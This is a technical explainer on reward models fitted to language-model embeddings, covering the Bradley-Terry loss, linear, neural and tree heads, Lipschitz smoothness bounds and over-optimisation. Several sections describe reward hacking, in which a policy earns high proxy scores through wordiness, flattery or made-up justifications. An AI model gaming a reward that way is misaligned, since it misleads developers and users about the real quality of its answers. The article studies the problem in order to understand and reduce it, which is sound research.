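# Learned reward models over embedding spaces: smoothness, generalisation and reward hacking

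## Embeddings, preferences and learned rewards

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. With enough of these choices, a computer can fit a function that reproduces them and also scores answers that no person has read. AI companies use these scores to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

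Most learned reward models compute a text's score from its embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces from the text. Whether the score makes sense for an answer outside the training data depends a good deal on which texts have similar embeddings.

### From text to vector to score

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer recommends blotting the stain and soaking the shirt in cold water. Another gives the same advice in different words. A third recommends a hot tumble dryer, which sets the stain, and a fourth discusses which wines go with fish. A language model can turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) gives typical sizes of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. Ideally, the points for the two blotting answers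 are close together and the point for the fish answer is farther away.

Language models tend to represent words with related meanings similarly, partly because these words often appear in similar contexts and similar representations help the model predict text. However, *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* points out that next-word prediction does not explicitly encourage similar inputs to have similar vectors. Dedicated embedding models therefore go through a further stage, contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as pulling the vectors of matching texts together and pushing those of dissimilar texts apart. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reward models mostly use a language model's hidden state,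 its internal vector after reading the prompt and response, and that language model may not have had contrastive training.

Even a good embedding puts related texts together, and related texts can differ greatly in quality. "Put it in a hot dryer" and "never put it in a hot dryer" give opposite advice but share a subject and most of their words. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that texts on one subject, even with opposite sentiments, typically get cosine similarities within a band 0.05 to 0.10 wide. A reward therefore has to pick out the directions in which good and bad answers differ, however small the differences, rather than rely on distance alone.

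The simplest way to turn an embedding *e* into a score is to take its dot product with a weight vector *w*, which means multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, where the first rises with practical detail and the second with digression (real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings). Raters prefer answer A, at (0.9, 0.1), to answer B, at (0.3, 0.6), and after many such choices the fitted weights are (2, −1). Answer A then scores 1.7 and answer B scores 0. The model can also score a new answer that nobody has rated. If its embedding is (0.8, 0.2), it scores 1.4, well above B and a little below A. Nearby embeddings get similar scores, though the scores can differ more when the weights are larger.

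### Three designs

The design that needs the least compute fits a small function, the reward head, to embeddings from a frozen language model. A developer runs each rated response through the model once, stores the vectors, and trains only the head on them. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters as the head. Training it on 10,000 samples and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 4,755 seconds on a graphics card for a lightly fine-tuned two-billion-parameter language model. The smallest head that Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* is a single vector of 2,048 weights, applied to the output of a frozen model that takes images and text as input. *OLIVIA* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions, giving each candidate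 action a linear score that is computed from a frozen model's hidden state and updated from feedback during use.

RLHF usually trains the whole network. The default described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is to attach a linear head to a language model's hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and fit both the model and the head to people's choices. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the result as a weight vector times an embedding. This is the same formula as for a linear head on frozen embeddings, but here the embedding changes during training. If raters consistently prefer one of the two dryer answers, training can push the answers' vectors apart, which a frozen embedding does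 not allow. However, nothing in the training objective keeps texts with related meanings close together, as they were in the original embedding.

Some methods mix the two approaches. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model inside a reward model and updates only the head while the chatbot trains. "Frozen embeddings" can therefore come from either a general-purpose model or a reward model, and the difference matters because the reward model has already learned from many preferences.

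A similarity reward doesn't use preferences. The developer embeds a target and scores each response by its cosine similarity to that target. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), the target is a stronger model's answer to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a reference text, and the reward is zero up to a similarity threshold and rises steadily to 1 above it. For agents that act on images, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes rewards that compare the embedding of a goal in words with the embedding of what the agent currently sees. *RLNVR* (2025) is close to a learned reward because it scores a new social media post by its similarity to earlier posts, weighted by how well those posts did, and keeps the best match.

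Here the reward depends only on the embedding, so the narrow range of similarities is a bigger problem than it is for a fitted head. If a wrong answer on the right subject has almost the same cosine similarity to the target as a right one, it gets almost the same reward, and there are no human preference labels to correct it.

### Optimising against a score

A score has consequences once a process uses it to make choices. The policy is the model or agent that produces the responses. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the quality it should track is the true reward. Nobody observes the true reward directly, because that would require careful human judgement of every response the policy might give.

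Experimenters get round this with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model of six billion parameters in place of human raters. They generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of them, and kept the rest for testing. Each response then has a gold score and a proxy score, so the experimenter can track how the two diverge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. However, a gold model has errors of its own, and this method cannot detect any that the proxy shares.

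Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise, draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, leaving the policy unchanged. More draws give a higher expected reward, though with diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy can produce text that the original model would almost never have written.

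KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ the one it started as, x the prompt and y a response drawn from π. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.2 for eight draws and about 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

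Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising or begins to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples of its own task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true reward.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through the proxy's errors rather than through quality. If raters tended to like numbered steps, a policy might give nine steps for removing a stain when only two are needed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery and made-up justifications among the common forms. The two terms seem worth keeping separate, because a policy can earn part of its score through errors while its true quality is still rising. Many authors,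 including Aouad and colleagues, use them interchangeably.

### The hope and the worry

Preference labels are expensive, especially when each one needs an expert, as Zhao and Jun (2026) observe about medical advice in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. If a language model's embedding already encodes most of what separates a good answer from a bad one, fitting a reward means finding a direction in that embedding space, and a modest number of comparisons might be enough. Gao and colleagues, who trained whole networks, saw very little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues trained small heads on frozen embeddings with 500 to 10,000 comparisons. These heads matched or beat reward models made by fine-tuning a language model when labels were scarce or very noisy. On questions of helpfulness the advantage did not last, and the lightly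 fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model did better and gained more from extra and cleaner labels.

The most striking result with few labels comes from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which fitted rewards to individual users of a chatbot comparison site. With 12 comparisons from each new user, the method predicted that user's other choices 81.0 per cent of the time, against 76.9 per cent for a general reward model. It also relied on vectors from a model already trained on preferences, a head that reused structure learned from other users, and a pool of unlabelled responses. A rival method with the same kind of head but no unlabelled pool reached 78.4 per cent, so perhaps a third of the gain over the general model comes from the head and the 12 labels.

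Li and colleagues trained a reward model without human preference labels. They trained a head to score a web caption above the same caption with a detail changed, such as a red fence turned blue, and used labelled data only to choose which layer of the network to use as the head's input. Their largest version scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a standard test of reward models for images and text.

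Learned rewards over embeddings are attractive because they need few labels and give graded feedback. A score computed from vectors can rank twenty answers that a pass/fail check would only mark as failed. If paraphrases have neighbouring vectors, a judgement about one wording also carries over to wordings that no rater saw. The strongest form of the hope is that a person judges a few dozen answers and the embedding extends those judgements, sensibly and smoothly, to everything else a policy might produce.

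Accuracy figures like the ones above come from comparisons that an experimenter collected, usually from much the same source as the training data. They may not hold under optimisation, where the policy determines which vectors get scored. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and if each score is quality plus some error, the winner will tend to be one whose error raised its score. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further from the training data. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

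The two-number example shows how this can happen. The best answer that any rater saw was at (0.9, 0.1) and scored 1.7. A vector at (3, −2) would score 8. The weights contain no record of where the rated examples stopped, so a linear score keeps rising in the same direction. Perhaps no text has that vector, or only nonsense does, but an optimiser will still search in that direction. Smoothness does not obviously prevent this, and Lambert suggests that it may even make things worse, since a strong optimiser is more likely to exploit a smooth reward surface.

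There is already some evidence that ordinary test accuracy does not detect the problem. When Li and colleagues used their heads to pick the best of 16 responses, a head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it helped. They then retrained a head on the policy's own successes and failures, as labelled by an automatic checker. Choosing captions with this head cut the rate at which they mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, even though its benchmark accuracy was lower than that of the heads it replaced. The same checker supplied the labels and measured success, which somewhat inflates the result. The frozen embedding evidently contained the information needed to catch those errors, but the earlier comparisons had not trained the head to use it.

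A small set of labels may also support less optimisation than it seems to. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence a policy can usefully use grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more units. A proxy trained on a few dozen labels might rank existing answers quite well but stop being useful soon after the policy starts to change.

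## Fitting a reward to embedding vectors

To fit a reward on frozen embeddings, a developer collects pairs of responses in which a person or a gold reward model has chosen the better one, and stores their embeddings. An optimiser then adjusts the reward head until the chosen responses mostly score higher than the rejected ones. Scoring a new response then takes one embedding and one pass through the head.

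A reinforcement learning paper, *OR Else* (2026), describes a typical recent setup. The embedding is the hidden state of a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model at the last token, a vector of 2,048 numbers. The head is a small neural network with about a million weights, trained in three passes over 8,000 preference pairs. After training, it ranked only 60 to 61 per cent of those same pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so even the training data can be hard to fit.

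### The loss and its gradient

Developers usually fit the head with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

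*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about raters that this formula requires. Each response must have a fixed true value, each rater must judge that value with some personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses must follow a logistic distribution. Real raters surely don't fit this exactly. For example, people might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of three scores can reproduce that.

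The 1952 Bradley-Terry model gives each item its own score, so it needs many comparisons per item. That works for a public chatbot ranking that Sun, Shen and Ton describe, which has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. But in a preference dataset, a response typically appears in just one comparison, and the responses a policy will write later appear in none. The solution dates from 1973, when the statistician Springall made an item's score a linear function of its measured features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that this regression describes modern reward models better than the original model does. The embedding supplies the features, so a model fitted to comparisons between a few responses can score every response.

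Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a linear head *w*, a chosen response with embedding e⁺ and a rejected one with embedding e⁻, the loss is

L(w) = −log σ(w·d), where d = e⁺ − e⁻

The loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the chosen response moves ahead. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the chain rule gives

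∇L = −(1 − σ(w·d)) d

A gradient step of size η therefore changes the weights from w to w + η(1 − σ(w·d)) d, adding a multiple of the difference d between two embeddings. The multiple is proportional to 1 − σ(w·d), the probability that the head currently gives to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.5 before training, close to 0 for pairs that the head ranks correctly by a wide margin, and close to 1 for pairs that it gets badly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares this weighting to hard-example mining, which concentrates training on difficult cases. But a mislabelled pair also looks like a difficult case, and its effect on the weights is greatest once the head has learned the right answer from other pairs.

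With a linear head the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Li and colleagues show that adding a quadratic penalty on the weights leaves exactly one solution. In the simplest case, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², it satisfies

w = (1/λ) E[σ(−w·d) d]

The fitted weights are an average of the pair differences that gives more weight to the pairs that the head still tends to misorder. The optimiser used in practice does not solve exactly this problem, but its settings hardly mattered. All 540 combinations of settings tried correctly ranked at least 99.5 per cent of pairs like the training pairs. Choosing among the 540 by their accuracy on other data changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 points.

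The choice of pairs mattered far more, as expected from the formula. Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions by how easily another model could detect the alteration, then trained one head on the most detectable quarter and another on the least detectable. The heads scored 59.7 and 60.3 per cent on one benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points on a separate test of detecting made-up details.

### Only differences count

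Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. If raters only compare answers to the same question, the amount added can also vary between prompts. A developer could add 10 to all answers about wine stains and subtract 5 from all answers about tax without changing any prediction. In a linear head, any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels out of *d*, so the comparisons do not determine its weight.

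As a result, a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, as Li and colleagues point out. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which compares responses to one prompt, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to block every answer that scores below 0.5, because the training data never determined how good an answer scoring 0.5 should be.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would determine these offsets. Sun, Shen and Ton recommend such comparisons because they produce cleaner labels. Two random answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, and raters make more mistakes when the gap is small. In a simplified model where answer quality follows a bell curve, raters choose correctly 67.5 per cent of the time at one variance and 84.3 per cent of the time when the variance is ten times larger. In experiments, comparing across prompts helped most when the answers to each prompt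 were alike, and did no obvious harm when they varied.

However, a gold reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, and it gives every response a numerical score, so any two responses can be compared, even across prompts. A person might struggle to say whether a good answer about stains is better than a good answer about tax. The gold model's scores may also contain arbitrary offsets between prompts if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs.

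### A worked example

Suppose again that each embedding has two numbers. A rater prefers response A, at (1, 0.2), to response B, at (0.2, 1), so d = (0.8, −0.8). The weights start at zero, so both responses score 0 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 × (0.8, −0.8) and the weights become (0.4, −0.4). A now scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, and B scores −0.32. The gap is 0.64, which raises the predicted chance to about 0.65.

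The head can also score responses that nobody rated, such as C at (0.9, 0.3), which is close to A, and D at (3, 0), which is far from all the others.

| Response | Embedding | Label | Score after one step | Score after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | chosen | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| B | (0.2, 1) | rejected | −0.32 | −0.54 |
| C | (0.9, 0.3) | none | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| D | (3, 0) | none | 1.20 | 2.03 |

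C's score looks sensible, since C resembles A and scores a little below it. D has the highest score, though the rater saw nothing like it. The head predicts a probability of about 0.71 that a rater would prefer D to A, which is higher than the probability it gives to the preference in its only training comparison.

More training widens the gap. With a single pair, larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. A quadratic penalty stops this growth. With λ = 1 the weights settle at about (0.30, −0.30), but all four scores shrink in proportion, so D still has the highest score.

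D's score is also much less certain than C's. The two numbers in each of A, B and C add up to 1.2, so these responses differ only in how that total is split. The rater's choice therefore gives information about the trade-off between the two numbers, but not about the effect of raising their total, which is 3 for D. The weights (−0.6, −1.4) fit the rater's choice just as well as (0.4, −0.4) and produce the same gaps between the scores of A, B and C, but they give D a score of −1.8, the lowest of the four. Training arrived at (0.4, −0.4) only because it started from zero.

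A larger dataset would test more directions, and we can measure how well it tests each one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) assumes that the true reward is linear in the embedding. With many comparisons, the error in the fitted weights then follows a bell curve. Its width in each direction depends on the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the comparisons reveal about the weights. If no pair tests a direction, the information in that direction is zero and the uncertainty has no limit. The paper uses this matrix to decide which pairs to label next.

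### Linear, neural-network and tree heads

A linear head's score changes at a constant rate in any direction, so it can't represent a preference for detail up to some point and for brevity beyond it, unless the embedding already has a coordinate for that. A neural network can represent this preference without such a coordinate. With the usual kind of small network, the score is a continuous surface made of flat pieces, so it can bend between the rated examples. Along any straight line, though, the surface has a last bend and is linear after it. A response like D could therefore get a very high or very low score, depending on the slope of the last piece.

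A boosted-tree head adds up the outputs of many small trees, where each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree compares single coordinates of the embedding with thresholds and outputs a fixed number for the branch that the embedding ends up in. Suppose one tree has a single threshold at 0.6 on the first coordinate, and outputs 0.3 above it and −0.3 below. A, C and D then all score 0.3, so D no longer beats A. No vector, however distant, can score more than the sum of the trees' highest outputs.

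A reward fitted with decision trees is a step function. For example, a tree that splits on the first coordinate at 0.6 can give opposite scores to two responses with values of 0.599 and 0.601, even if their embeddings are otherwise identical. Using hundreds of trees usually makes the steps smaller but does not remove them. A continuous embedding therefore does not guarantee a continuous reward.

Sun, Shen and Ton needed a different training objective for trees, because their Bradley-Terry loss requires running the same network on both responses and subtracting one score from the other. They split each comparison into two examples, one labelled as a win and one as a loss. They then trained an ordinary classifier to predict wins and used its log-odds as the score.

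They then compared a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network of the same design and a boosted-tree classifier in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and different numbers of labels and rates of label error. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and a gold model scored that choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but the Bradley-Terry network did better than they did when fewer than about 10 per cent of labels were wrong. The comparison is useful because the Bradley-Terry loss is such a common default that developers may not consider alternatives.

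### When the fitted reward approaches the true one

Sun, Shen and Ton also proved a convergence result for neural-network heads trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The theorem has several conditions:

- The true reward is a function of the embedding, so two texts with the same vector must be equally good.
- That function is smooth.
- Raters' preferences are rarely close to certain.
- The network is sparse, with bounded weights and a size that grows suitably with the data, and training gets close to the best fit that such a network allows.

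Under these conditions, the average error in the predicted preferences falls to zero as the number of comparisons grows. The differences between fitted scores also approach the true differences over most of the region the data cover, so the head recovers the true reward there up to an added constant.

The bound on the error shrinks more slowly when the embedding has more coordinates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of coordinates, and k is larger for smoother rewards and for data with fewer near-certain preferences. If k = 2, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons for an embedding with two coordinates. With 2,048 coordinates, it takes 2^1025 times as many, which is more than anyone could collect.

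So the theorem offers no useful guarantee for 10,000 comparisons and a real embedding. Small heads do learn from datasets of that size, which suggests that the true reward depends mostly on a few directions or is close to linear, neither of which the theorem assumes. The theorem also bounds only an average over pairs that resemble the training pairs, and D could have any score without changing that average much.

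The proof converts an error in a predicted probability p into an error in the reward by dividing by p(1 − p), so the same small error in probability produces a reward error about 25 times larger when p is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality. That conflicts with their case for comparing across prompts, where larger gaps in quality make the labels more reliable. The best gap is presumably somewhere in between and would depend on how careful the raters are.

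### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that, for some purposes, a learned reward only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If one response is truly better than another, it should get the higher score, but the size of the gap doesn't matter. For example, best-of-n picks the same winner whether three responses score 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. They also use this argument to justify the classifier, whose scores need not match Bradley-Terry probabilities.

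The argument holds for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best half the time and the worst half the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 100, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 50. A penalty on KL divergence also makes the gaps matter, because it weighs each gain in reward against how far the policy has to move.

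Order consistency is also hard to guarantee from noisy labels. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that if the raters are accurate, a model that nearly always agrees with them will mostly agree with the true order. In one case covered by their formula, the model has to agree with 99.75 per cent of the labels and the raters have to be right at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly all pairs, but the proof still guarantees the right order for only about 75 per cent of pairs. Actual performance may be much better than this bound, but only experiments can show that.

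### Frozen embeddings against trained networks

The main experiment on whether to train only the head is in *Reusing Embeddings*, where Sun and colleagues compared small heads with fine-tuned language models. They took prompts from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset with separate sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had three language models write ten responses to each prompt. They used a gold reward model to pick the better response in randomly selected pairs. They varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and added errors to the labels at rates of about 5, 30, 40 and 45 per cent. Errors were more common when two responses had similar gold scores, as they would be with human raters.

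All the small heads used frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. One head was a three-layer network, and another was a set of boosted trees. The comparison models were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and the older, smaller GPT-2.

| Reward model | Time on an ordinary processor | Time on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on embeddings | 8 seconds | not given |
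| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Lightly fine-tuned Gemma 2B | not given | 4,755 seconds |

These times cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000, but not computing the embeddings. A developer computes those once and can then fit as many heads as needed. If the model that writes the responses also supplies the embeddings, they are a by-product of generation. Testing is faster too. By the paper's estimate, scoring 500 responses to each test prompt with a language-model reward could take more than 100 hours on a graphics card, whereas a head needs about a minute once the embeddings exist.

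The heads beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less between runs. Fine-tuned Gemma 2B overtook the heads on helpfulness as the labels improved, but the heads kept up with it on harmlessness at every level of label quality.

This pattern makes sense because noisy labels carry little information. If errors are random, a label with a 5 per cent error rate carries roughly a hundred times as much information as one with a 45 per cent error rate, so 10,000 of the noisiest labels carry less information than 500 of the cleanest. A small head has less capacity to memorise the errors, and it starts from an embedding that already separates many good answers from bad ones. A frozen embedding becomes a limitation once the labels are good enough for the network to learn new distinctions from them. Harmlessness may have needed fewer new distinctions because a refusal looks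 very different from a harmful answer, although the experiment did not test this.

The final test was best-of-500, which moves the policy by only about 5 units of KL divergence, so the comparison does not show which reward would survive longer reinforcement learning. (The same paper also tested averaging several heads as a defence against over-optimisation.)

Other results also depend on what the embedding already contains. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a small head that outperformed conventional reward models despite having less than 0.005 per cent as many parameters. It uses a language model's hidden states during reasoning. Earlier research had found that these states contain much information about confidence in the answer, often in linear form, which is close to ideal for fitting a reward to a frozen embedding.

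Li and colleagues found that training only a head on frozen embeddings did as well as training the whole network when the training pairs were captions with one altered detail. When they used 15,000 curated preference pairs, training the whole network raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3 per cent. Curated responses can differ in many ways at once, so it seems plausible that the network had to reorganise its embeddings to pick out the differences that mattered.

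Sun and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Deep learning has mostly succeeded by training whole networks end to end, including their internal representations, and language-model embeddings come from training for text generation rather than for judging quality. Computing is also getting cheaper, which weakens the main practical reason to keep the network frozen. They accept that their argument for frozen embeddings may hold only for a limited time, and they call for general-purpose embeddings designed for rewards. With such an embedding, the head would still take little compute to train, but someone would have to train a large network on preferences to produce the embedding.

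## What smoothness guarantees and how it is measured

A reward head gives similar scores to nearby embeddings, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. The Lipschitz constant is the most the score can change per unit of distance between embeddings. We can use it to work out how much a rating limits the score of a new answer at a given distance, and when a smooth reward is certain to be wrong.

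### The Lipschitz constant

For a reward r that gives every embedding a score, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L that satisfies

|r(e₁) − r(e₂)| ≤ L‖e₁ − e₂‖

for every pair of embeddings e₁ and e₂, where ‖e₁ − e₂‖ is the straight-line distance between them. L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance, so a smaller L means a smoother reward. If L is 2, two answers whose embeddings are 0.1 apart can differ in score by at most 0.2.

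For a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector. The score gap is w·(e₁ − e₂), and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|w·e₁ − w·e₂| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e₁ − e₂‖

The weights (2, −1) from the first wine-stain example have a length of about 2.24, which is the model's smoothness constant. Answer A, at (0.9, 0.1), and answer B, at (0.3, 0.6), are 0.78 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 1.75. The actual gap is 1.7, close to the limit because the line from B to A runs almost parallel to the weights. Moving at right angles to the weights doesn't change the score, so an answer at (1.4, 1.1) scores 1.7, the same as A, even though it is 1.12 away. The constant limits how much the scores of nearby answers can differ, but it doesn't require distant answers to score differently.

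A small constant doesn't stop a score from rising indefinitely with distance either. The vector at (3, −2) scored 8, which is 6.3 more than A. At its distance of 2.97 from A, the constant allows a rise of up to 6.6.

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) points out that neural-network heads with the usual activation functions and bounded weights also have a finite Lipschitz constant. This constant can be large, because each layer can multiply the slope of the one before. Boosted trees have no finite constant, because their scores jump between embeddings on either side of a threshold, however close together those embeddings are.

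The Lipschitz constant depends on the scales of the scores and the embeddings. Multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times larger, and doubling every embedding halves it. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the scores, since a gap of 1 always means a 73 per cent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. But typical distances differ between embedding models, so interpreting a constant of 2 requires knowing how far apart the embeddings of ordinary answers are.

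Language models use the same formula, scoring each possible next word by the dot product of its vector with the embedding of the preceding text. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, show that these scores have a Lipschitz constant L equal to the length of the longest word vector. If two passages have embeddings a distance d apart, the KL divergence between their next-word probabilities is at most 2Ld. This guarantees smoothness for next-word prediction, the task that shaped the embedding, but the argument does not extend to the quality of an answer.

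### Smooth over vectors, texts or policies

People use "smooth" for three easily confused properties of a reward system. The Lipschitz constant of a reward head bounds how fast the score can change as the embedding changes.

A developer may care more about whether the score is smooth over texts, for example whether a paraphrase keeps its score. This depends on the embedding model as well as the head. An edit can change the score by at most L times the distance it moves the embedding, so even a smooth head can give a paraphrase a very different score if the embedding moves a long way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies edits that preserve meaning but reverse the reward model's preference. Similar wording is not the right standard for smoothness over texts, because a tiny edit such as adding "never" to "put it in a hot dryer" should change the score a lot.

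The policy's objective can also be smooth over the policy's parameters, so that a small change to these weights hardly changes the policy's average reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards optima that are flat in this sense. This flatness does not determine how steep the reward is over embeddings.

### How far a rating carries

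Suppose the true reward t is a function of the embedding with Lipschitz constant Lₜ, and the proxy reward p has constant Lₚ. At the embedding e₀ of a rated answer, the two differ by at most ε. A new answer has an embedding e at distance d from e₀. We can bound the proxy's error on the new answer by going through the rated one:

|p(e) − t(e)| ≤ |p(e) − p(e₀)| + |p(e₀) − t(e₀)| + |t(e₀) − t(e)|

The middle term is at most ε, and the Lipschitz constants limit the other two to Lₚd and Lₜd. Therefore

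|p(e) − t(e)| ≤ ε + (Lₚ + Lₜ)d

If both constants are 2 and ε is 0.1, the error is at most 0.3 at a distance of 0.05 and at most 2.1 at a distance of 0.5. An error of 2.1 in the score gap between two answers is enough to make them look equally good when raters would prefer one of them 89 per cent of the time. At a distance of 3 the bound is 12.1, which is probably larger than any real difference between answers, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

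The bound describes the worst case, where the proxy rises and the true reward falls, each as steeply as it can. If they rise and fall together, the error grows more slowly or not at all. Making the proxy smoother helps only up to a point, because even with a completely flat proxy, whose constant is zero, the error can grow by Lₜ per unit of distance as the true reward changes.

Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so a version of the bound for pairs is more realistic. Let ε now be the error in the proxy's gap between two rated answers, and suppose two new answers lie within a distance d of the first and second rated answers respectively. The error in the new gap is at most ε + 2(Lₚ + Lₜ)d. With the same constants, an ε of 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, this bound is 0.5, so the proxy ranks the new pair correctly whenever their true rewards differ by more than 0.5. In practice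 nobody knows ε, because a label records only which answer a rater preferred, not by how much.

Tao and colleagues use nearly the same argument to justify making extra training data without writing any text. Their method, LENS, compresses each 4,096-number embedding to 16 numbers, adds a little random noise and expands the result into a new embedding. Each new embedding keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it came from. They prove a bound on how much this can shrink the reward gap in a pair. The proof assumes a slightly weaker condition called Hölder continuity, under which the scores of two answers a distance d apart can differ by at most L·d^α, with α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 gives the Lipschitz condition, and a smaller α allows much sharper changes over short distances. With L = 2 and α = 0.5, for instance, two answers 0.01 apart can differ by 0.2, ten times what the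 Lipschitz condition allows.

To test the theorem, Tao and colleagues trained a reference reward on 100,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward gap was 2.86 for the original pairs and 2.64 for the synthetic pairs, and 93.9 per cent of the synthetic pairs kept their original order. This confirms that a learned reward is fairly smooth near real examples, but human judgement can't be tested the same way because a synthetic embedding has no text for a person to read.

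Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more informative about quality. They expanded a set of 1,000 comparisons fourfold with synthetic pairs, trained a head on the result and used it to choose the best of 16 responses. A separate gold reward model gave the chosen texts an average score of 1.96, compared with 1.43 without the synthetic pairs. Expanding the data by generating and labelling new text raised the score less, from 1.49 to 1.78. So extending a label to other vectors seems to help, at least over short distances. Part of the gain may come from the noise itself, which makes the head less likely to fit steep slopes to individual examples.

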